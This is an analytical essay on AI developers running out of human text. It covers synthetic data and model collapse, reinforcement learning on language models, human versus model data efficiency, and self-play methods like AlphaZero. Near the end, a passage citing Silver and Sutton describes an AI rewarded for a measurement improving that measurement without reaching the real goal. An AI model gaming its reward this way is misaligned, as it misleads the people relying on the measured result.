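Training on a model's own output has a bad reputation because of model collapse. If each model learns from text that the previous one wrote, quality can fall from one generation to the next. Rare things disappear first. If a model mentions a fact in one document in a thousand, on average, and writes a thousand documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. The next model would then never learn the fact, and neither would any model trained on that model's output. Mistakes can accumulate in a similar way.

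This happens when synthetic text replaces human text. If the developer keeps the original documents in the mixture, each generation of models has another chance to learn the rare fact. Kim and colleagues say this mixing is why their models improved instead of collapsing. Developers can do the same with the human text they have stored.

Checking the synthetic text also helps, but a verifier can catch errors far more easily in code than in history or biology. Mohri and colleagues expect large models to tolerate obvious junk but to learn a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen, if it appears often enough. They found few pages in Common Crawl that contradicted the correct answers to test questions. Mistakes in AI-written text usually look like good text, so a large model's tolerance for junk gives little protection against them.

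The experiments do not show what happens when human text becomes a small part of the mixture. If the need for text doubles each year while the human supply stays the same, synthetic text would have to make up half of a single-pass training set after one year of shortage and about 94 per cent after four.

### Would the savings survive at the largest scale?

Kim and colleagues found savings of similar size at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They also fitted a curve to each recipe's loss as the amount of text grows, and the curves have nearly the same shape. If that stays true with more text, the saving will be the same at any scale. But Microsoft's collection has 29 trillion distinct tokens, about 18,000 times as many as the largest test, and four points are too few to tell whether the saving would hold at that size.

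The actual saving may be smaller, for two reasons. The experiments on ensembles, small batches and unfiltered text all used dense models, while many leading models are sparse. Leading developers also keep their training recipes secret and may already use some of these methods, in which case the models of 2026 already include part of the saving.

The amount of computing required may be a bigger obstacle. Copying the five-model ensemble with Microsoft's 29 trillion tokens would take models with about 200 trillion parameters each and roughly 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 15 times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Even a single model with the same proportions and strong weight decay, which in the experiments helped about as much as doubling the text, would need 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Smaller models would get part of the benefit with less computing.

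The next table shows how long each saving would postpone a shortage if it did carry over. If computing grows 1.55-fold a year, as it might once spending levels off, the need for text grows by about 25 per cent a year instead of doubling, so the same saving lasts about three times as long.

| Method | Worth this many times the text | Delay in years, compute growing fourfold | Delay in years, compute growing 1.55-fold |
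|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting from partly hidden text | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten pages, joined or lengthened | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Strong weight decay, best single model trained | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Best ensemble trained | 3.75 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited ensemble | 5.17 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

The table has no separate row for the infinite-parameter saving because the unlimited ensemble already includes infinitely large models. The ensemble figures are in addition to the gains from repetition, since the standard recipe in that comparison also used the best number of passes over its text. If the gains from the unlimited ensemble, the hidden tokens and the rewritten pages all multiplied, they would be equivalent to having about 12 times as much text. With computing growing fourfold a year, that would postpone a shortage by 3.6 years, from early 2029 to late 2032 in the simplest of the earlier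 forecasts. Nobody has tested all three together, and their gains probably overlap because all three work partly by making it harder for a model to memorise its training text.

Such a delay gives researchers more time to find a new paradigm before text runs short. But it also gives developers a familiar use for their surplus compute, with a return they can estimate from small experiments, so they have less reason to spend it on a method that may not work at all.

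## Is reinforcement learning on language models already the shift?

RL already lets developers use large amounts of compute without new text. They began moving compute to it in 2024, well before they ran short of text, and their models improved faster. That looks a lot like the shift the argument predicts. The main objection is that RL still starts from a model trained on human text. The answer therefore depends largely on whether RL teaches that model new abilities or mostly brings out ones it already had.

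### How RL turns compute into training data

To run RL, a developer needs tasks and a verifier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes symbolic verifiers, such as compilers and proof checkers, from learned ones, which are models trained to judge answers. A hybrid might run a program's tests and then use a model to judge the code's style.

The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the verifier scores them. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the usual formula:

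advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. Right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. This gives each right attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. After many such adjustments, the model may get the problem right five times out of eight.

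If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The model doesn't change, however much compute the attempts took. The same happens if all eight succeed, so a task is useful only while the model solves it sometimes but not always. Khatri and colleagues use groups of 16 attempts. About 15 per cent of such groups contain a success if the model solves the problem once in 100 tries, but only 0.16 per cent do if it solves it once in 10,000.

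Successful attempts can add up to a lot of training data. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 35 billion active parameters, like Microsoft's, uses about 7 × 10^14 FLOP on an attempt of 10,000 tokens. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10^26 FLOP yields about 140 million correct solutions, or 1.4 trillion tokens. Microsoft had only 0.3 trillion distinct tokens of mathematics text. But with 50,000 problems, the developer would have almost 3,000 correct solutions to each, and most of them would teach the model very little, so problems would be the scarce input.

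Without a base model, more attempts wouldn't help. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing a particular ten-token answer.

### Better models from much the same base

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit had separate trend lines for reasoning models and for earlier ones. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models.

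Epoch AI also estimates that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40 per cent that October. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so RL can't easily explain a change in April, though this method is unlikely to give an exact date.

OpenAI's own models are more direct evidence. The table sets their pretraining loss beside their scores on Epoch AI's index.

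| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.2 |

o3 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only 7 points, despite having a much better base model. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's big investment in pretraining, beat GPT-4o by 9 points but scored well below o3. Lorica (2026) gives slightly different scores for GPT-4o and o3, 127 and 149, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and attributes much of the gain to RL.

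Some of that gain comes from letting the model write more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. RL made the model somewhat better at a given answer length, but it helped more by enabling the model to make good use of answers about 30 times longer. The developer has to pay for the extra tokens every time somebody uses the model.

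Base models have also continued to matter. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good bases, index scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent), so roughly half of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models.

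### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers have mostly tried to settle this by giving the base model more attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem within 1,000 attempts and the RL model solves it in one, RL has made the model more reliable, but the base model could already find the solution.

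Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL models solve more problems than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but that the base models catch up and often overtake them when given many. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After RL, the model solves A in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 10.5 to 30 per cent. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the RL model solves only A.

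Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised the 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Other researchers had also found in 2025 that long RL training could widen the range of problems a model solves, mainly where the base model had been weak.

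The same researchers compared the strategies the models used, such as exhaustive search or algebra. The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question and the RL model 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the RL model's answers followed a strategy that the base model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new to it, since a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44 per cent of the time.

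Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which of an RL model's token choices improve its performance. On 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for schools, RL had raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers then generated answers with the base model, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4 per cent, which recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL.

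The RL model always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that one word raised its success rate to 13.2 per cent. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement didn't either, reaching only 14.7 per cent.

So the base model could already do nearly all of the work, but it didn't reliably change course when it needed to. In one problem it missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the RL model checked for one. Whether checking at the right time counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define one.

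The distinction is even harder to draw for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so a pass@1024 test will almost certainly score it as a failure. If RL on shorter problems teaches the model to get each step right 90 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem 12 per cent of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the problem is new.

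These experiments were also small. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 1.6 million attempts, compared with more than 100 million for Beam, the model in Lambert's example. Longer training could plausibly produce more new behaviour.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

The mathematical results of 2026 show that RL can produce solutions that people had not already written down, so it need not stop at the edge of human knowledge. In October, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). No text on the web contained those solutions. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*.

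The results don't show that RL no longer depends on the base model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki links them to pretraining, with groundbreaking mathematics starting to appear from a model with a loss of about 0.76. By then, OpenAI had been applying heavy RL for more than a year to models with a loss near 0.9. If RL alone had been enough, such results would probably have come sooner. Most likely, the better base model could solve more problems in at least some of its attempts, and RL made those successes reliable.

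Mathematics also suits RL unusually well, because a program can check a formal proof completely. The limit on what RL can achieve may be much lower in subjects without such a check.

### Does practice in one subject help in others?

A method would have to work across many subjects to replace human text as the main source of a model's abilities. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effect on other subjects was unpredictable. On many other tasks, one of the two models got better and the other got worse, although both had trained on the same problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved programming but did not help in every other subject.

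The researchers suggest that RL changes which strategies a model tends to use, and that this change carries over to problems the model treats as similar. This helps if the favoured strategy also works on those problems. If it doesn't, the model is less likely to try one that would.

The leading models show some of the same unevenness. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each of these tasks and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their RL on working within those limits. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

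Pretraining has the advantage of breadth. A model that learns to predict the whole web picks up something about almost every subject, and nobody has to choose the subjects in advance.

### How much more compute can RL use?

Early RL on language models used little compute. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for the RL that produced R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $200,000. The change in training signal therefore didn't need a huge surplus of compute, although it did need a strong base model, which had taken far more compute to train.

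Ord uses OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3 to estimate how quickly the returns fall. Raising a model's score on the AIME from 20 to 80 per cent took about 100 times as much compute when the model was in use, or about 10,000 times as much compute in RL training. Ord thinks developers would need to increase RL compute a millionfold to match the gain from one generation of GPT models, which used to take 100 times as much pretraining compute.

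One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt in RL. In pretraining, every token gives the model a correction, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord calculates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from RL as from pretraining.

Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because RL started from such a small share. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before further gains required large increases in total compute.

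Epoch AI's *how far can reasoning models scale* similarly predicted in 2025 that RL compute would soon catch up with the rest of training and then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Lambert's finding that RL now uses more compute than pretraining suggests that it has already caught up. At fourfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years and a millionfold increase takes ten.

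Ord's estimate relies mainly on one company's charts and one competition, and better methods could improve the returns. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing which methods do. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, M is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times M brings 91 per cent of the possible gain and 100 times M brings 99 per cent. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

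Some changes to the method raise the ceiling, while others only help a model reach it sooner. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A larger base model helped even more. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger, sparse model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the RL compute.

The curve assumes a fixed base model and a fixed set of tasks, and Khatri and colleagues increased compute by making more passes over about 53,000 mathematics problems. Their ceiling therefore applies to that setup, not to RL in general. But a developer can't keep improving a model just by training it for longer on the same tasks or the same text.

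OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling again in 2026, which fits Ord's forecast fairly well. Companies may have gone back to pretraining partly because further RL had become expensive.

### Models that write their own tasks

If tasks are scarce, a model could write them as well as solve them. Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Absolute Zero* (2025), where one language model proposes small programming puzzles and then attempts to solve them. Given a program, it has to predict the output for an input or find an input that produces a given output. In a third kind of puzzle, it has to write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the puzzle is valid and the answer is right.

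The model also receives a score for each puzzle it proposes, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or 0 if every attempt fails. It scores 0.875 for a puzzle it solves in one attempt out of eight, and 0 for one it always solves. The model therefore learns to write puzzles that are hard but possible for it, which are the ones it can learn from through RL.

This raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming tests by 10.2 points, without any tasks written by people. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

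Like other RL on language models, this method would fail the deletion test. It removes the need for people to write each task, but only where a program can check the answer by running it. A model could also propose endless legal disputes or marketing plans, but a Python interpreter can't check whether it handled them well.

### Buying tasks and experts

Developers pay people for work of that kind. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, companies that supply expert data and RL environments (simulated workplaces for training models) already earn billions of dollars a year. Two of them, Mercor and Surge, advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. Learned verifiers then apply the experts' marking schemes.

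As a rough estimate, if 300 experts each spend 100 hours on a skill at $100 an hour, the skill costs $3 million, and a billion dollars pays for about 330 skills. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so a leading developer could afford thousands of skills at that price. According to the essay, even very inefficient training can pay off because a company spreads the cost over billions of uses. That works best for common tasks, since a skill that few customers need may never earn back its $3 million.

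Unlike text, a task also stops being useful for RL once the model always solves it, so each better model needs harder tasks. In programming and mathematics, developers can find these in real software projects or among open problems. In medicine or law, they need experts who can write cases that the model still gets wrong and recognise a good answer, and fewer people can do this as models improve.

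Waiting for results also slows RL. A program's tests may finish in seconds, but it can take years to learn whether a business strategy or a new school curriculum worked. A developer with more chips can make more attempts at these slow tasks, but can't get the scores any sooner. RL on such tasks has to rely on expert judgement or a trusted simulation, and both depend on what people already know.

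## Does human learning show that a less data-hungry method exists?

People learn law or medicine without hundreds of experts writing practice cases for each skill, and they learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. The argument's fourth premise relies heavily on this, because it shows that a learner can need little text. How strongly it supports the premise depends on what else people learn from and what they are born with.

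### The size of the gap

In June 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compared how much language people and AI models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, which he rounds to 200 million. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times his rounded figure for a person, and 200 trillion is a million times. The 40 trillion that Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout is 200,000 times.

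Estimates of how many words people hear vary, but the variation is small compared with the gap between people and language models. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on training small models through feedback, estimates that people hear 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 30,000 times as many words as the top of that range.

People also learn physical skills from less data than robots do. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's first 16 years of life as training.

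### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Perhaps evolution corresponds to pretraining, and childhood only to the later stages of training.

The human genome looks too small to store as many learned values as a large language model does. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 0.75 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 2,700 times as much. Dwarkesh Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the goals that the brain's learning works towards.

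That rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but a good starting point can be compact. Samuel Knoche, who argues on the forum LessWrong that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues. Before training a model on text, they trained it on 160 million tokens of patterns that a computer had generated from simple random rules. The model then learned from text about 1.5 times as fast as one without this preparation. So a short program for generating patterns can save some data, but a factor of 1.5 is far too small to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

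Evolution also doesn't explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. He gives no measurements, and a good model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once.

### Sights and sounds

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. A person is awake for about 380 million seconds in their first 18 years. At 30 tokens a second, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues chose for video, that makes 11 billion tokens. Dwarkesh Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions. Llama 4 Scout's training set would still be up to 3,500 times larger than these estimates.

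Knoche counts bits instead and gets the opposite result. The eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits a second, or about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. That is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But most of this visual input is repetitive, because one second of looking at a room is much like the next. The essayist Gwern calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*.

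Blind and deaf people provide better evidence. Losing sight or hearing doesn't greatly damage general intelligence, which suggests that the amount of sensory data people take in isn't what makes them intelligent. Gwern notes that deaf and blind people may do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Dwarkesh Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

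This shows that people can learn without much of the sensory data most people get, but not that they could learn without any. A blind child still hears, handles objects and learns what happens when those objects fall. No human case shows that a learner could reach general competence from 200 million tokens of text alone.

### Larger brains, larger models

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Dwarkesh Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, people may need less data because their brains are larger. But under the scaling law, even making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by at most about a factor of ten.

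That limit comes from models trained in the usual way. Gwern proposes training far larger models on small, varied datasets with unusually large parameter updates, and suspects that they would eventually generalise as people do, but presents the idea as speculative. Kim and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that strong weight decay lets larger models keep improving on scarce text, though their largest models were tens of thousands of times smaller than the brain by this measure.

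### Training on a child's supply of words

Researchers can test part of the comparison by training a language model on only as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training data. Since 2025 it has also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over that data.

The usual grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a score for Pythia-410M, an ordinary small language model trained on far more data.

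| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75 |
| Pythia-410M | about 230 billion | 80.5 |
| Individual adults | not measured | about 90 |

GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. Trained on 10 million words, it matched Pythia, which was trained on about 20,000 times as much text. The actual saving is smaller, because Pythia may have neared its final score long before training ended, and the 2024 rules let models train on the same text any number of times. Even so, models can evidently learn most basic grammar without trillions of tokens.

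Harder tests show a larger gap between models and people. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words barely beat chance at judging how to form questions. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. Adding training text, up to 100 million words, mainly improves what a model already does fairly well. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models also fall short of people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

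Children don't seem to owe their advantage to better text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Ordering the text from easy to hard has not consistently helped. Pictures have not helped either. No entry in the competition's image-and-text track beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than they did. But the organisers supplied the pictures already processed by another model, which may have held entrants back.

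Changes to the training objective or the model's design have helped most. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in the two main text-only tracks, although the cap on passes through the training data limited how much compute entrants could usefully use. This finding is more consistent with a shortage of ideas than with a shortage of compute.

New ideas have not brought steady progress. The 2025 winner in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while a version of GPT-BERT that the organisers trained for comparison averaged 63.0. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the new leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75 per cent. That is still below GPT-BERT's 86. Most entrants have small academic budgets, so their pace is a weak guide to what a leading company could do if it tried.

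### Learning from a few examples

Knoche thinks it fairer to compare an educated adult with a model that has finished pretraining, since both have already learned a lot. A leading model will often learn a new notation from one example in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. On such tasks, models can need as few examples as people do.

But a model needs a great deal of data before it can learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In-context learning depends on these heads, which form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 12 to 25 times Dwarkesh Patel's figure for the number of tokens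 in an entire childhood.

Children learn how to learn much sooner than language models do. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. With κ at 10.6, the lowest of Frank's five estimates, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

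Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. A similar measure of how fast the models learned each word stayed close to 1. Children's brains mature in those years, and older children talk more, so learning to learn may account for only part of the acceleration in children. Larger language models may start to accelerate later, when in-context learning appears. The experiment therefore shows that small models lack something at this stage, but not that they could never acquire it.

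### How much of the gap could disappear?

Knoche argues that several ordinary causes, including prior knowledge, together explain the gap. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the familiar objects in a simple video game, such as ladders and keys, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A computer that starts with no prior knowledge is always in the same position as people playing the disguised version. Even so, a system called EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, though it did very badly on some that need long exploration.

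Model size may explain much of the gap in driving. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. The tenfold limit on how much data a larger model can save doesn't apply here, because it assumes the best split between size and data, and a model that is too small may fall short however much data it gets. Developers of language models had little reason to save data while text was cheap and plentiful.

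Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that no existing general-purpose learner could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it instead of their far harder methods. Knoche agrees that a few ideas are missing, but he gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving.

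Nobody has measured all these causes on a common scale, so it isn't clear that together they reach 100,000. The results with small language models count somewhat against Knoche, since models given as many words as a five-year-old has heard still can't do what the child can. But these models lack the child's senses and evolved starting point, and he expects both to matter.

### Would a human-like learner need more compute?

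Knoche expects most methods that save data to need more compute, because the learner would replay old experience, plan, and practise in imagination. That would support the argument's third premise, that surplus compute is most useful to methods that need little text. Byrnes guesses instead that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. Knoche thinks it would take at least a thousand times more compute than that.

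A leading developer could supply the compute for either guess, and for a rough estimate based on the brain's size. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters trained once on 200 million tokens would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand times as much computation per token would bring the total to about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Developers may therefore already have enough compute to train such a learner and lack only the method.

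The human example gives little help in finding a less data-hungry method, because neuroscientists don't know the brain's learning rule. According to Gwern, the biologically plausible rules researchers have proposed work no better than backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's parameters, and often work worse. Gwern also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggesting that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. A model can store far more facts than a person in far fewer connections, so the brain may learn better from little data without being better at learning in general.

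### Do developers need one?

Developers can tolerate wasteful training because they spread its cost over many uses. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, the training cost is only 10 cents per session.

Spreading the cost doesn't help when too few examples exist. An insurer may have only a few dozen files that show how it handles an unusual type of claim, and an AI developer can't buy thousands more real ones. In-context learning may be enough if the files fit in a prompt and the task is close to something the model already knows. Otherwise the work needs a learner that can manage with a few dozen examples, as a new employee does. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that software engineers face unfamiliar problems daily, and would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026. AI developers can still earn a lot from common tasks with current methods, which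 weakens the commercial case for an expensive search for a better learner.

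## Which other approaches could run on computing instead of human text?

Several groups are funding the search for another approach, and most of them aren't trying to copy the brain. Some want systems to learn by trial and error without human examples, and others want them to learn from video. Some are working on models that keep learning after release, or are using computers to search for the learning method itself. A method that avoids text may still depend on other data that is just as scarce, so surplus computing helps most where it can produce the data as well as process it.

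### How AlphaZero turned compute into data

AlphaZero is still the clearest case of compute replacing human examples. Its neural network looked at a board position and produced two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program explored 800 continuations, concentrating on the moves that looked best so far. The share of continuations that began with each move, π, was usually a better guide than the network's first guess p. Once the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce

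(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term brings the forecast closer to the real result, and the second brings the network's initial move probabilities closer to the search results. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but half of the continuations in the search began with it, training would push that probability towards 50 per cent. The next search then started from better probabilities and produced better targets.

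DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science* reports that the chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours, and later won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against it. All of AlphaZero's training data came from playing itself, and adding chips produced more games.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, write that reinforcement learning systems trained in simulation could potentially scale without limit, but acknowledge that these systems never made the leap to reality. They attribute this to the difference between the closed problems of simulation, which have one precise reward, and the open-ended problems of reality, which have many vague ones.

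The rules of a game determine which moves are allowed, exactly what follows from each, and who wins. Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent of equal strength, so its games were rarely hopeless or too easy. A program learning to run a business would have no such rules and no evenly matched opponent.

Even a game can be too complicated for an AI system to learn from scratch. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 of their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. StarCraft has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the real world should be harder.

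### What could replace the rules?

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously for months or years, acting through computers, instruments and robots. These agents would learn from what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which are scores based on measured consequences. A cooking assistant, for example, would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. An expert who judges an idea before anyone tries it can reward only what already looks good to them, which limits what the system can discover.

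Silver and Sutton suggest letting people choose the goal through a second neural network that turns measurements into a score. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent would learn to raise that score. The user's feedback would adjust how the network calculates it, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

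Rewarding an AI for improving a measurement can fail, because the measurement can improve without the goal getting any closer. For example, a beta blocker lowers a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton think developers can often correct such a reward step by step, but accept that this isn't guaranteed to get it exactly right.

Slow feedback is an obstacle here, as it is in RL on language models. Suppose a health assistant needed as many trials as AlphaZero needed games, each trial took a week, and a million people took part. Training would take 44 weeks instead of AlphaZero's nine hours, and the assistant's early advice would be close to random. Scale AI, which has an interest in the matter because it sells training data and evaluations, notes that real-world signals of success can also be infrequent or hard to interpret. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the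 delay and consider it a possible safety benefit, because it would slow AI self-improvement.

*AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来*, a contributed commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, argues that the scarce input is a reliable way to check a model's output, rather than data. Physical predictions, such as where a ball will roll, can be checked against what happens. Code and proofs can also be checked reliably, but judgements about taste and business still depend on people.

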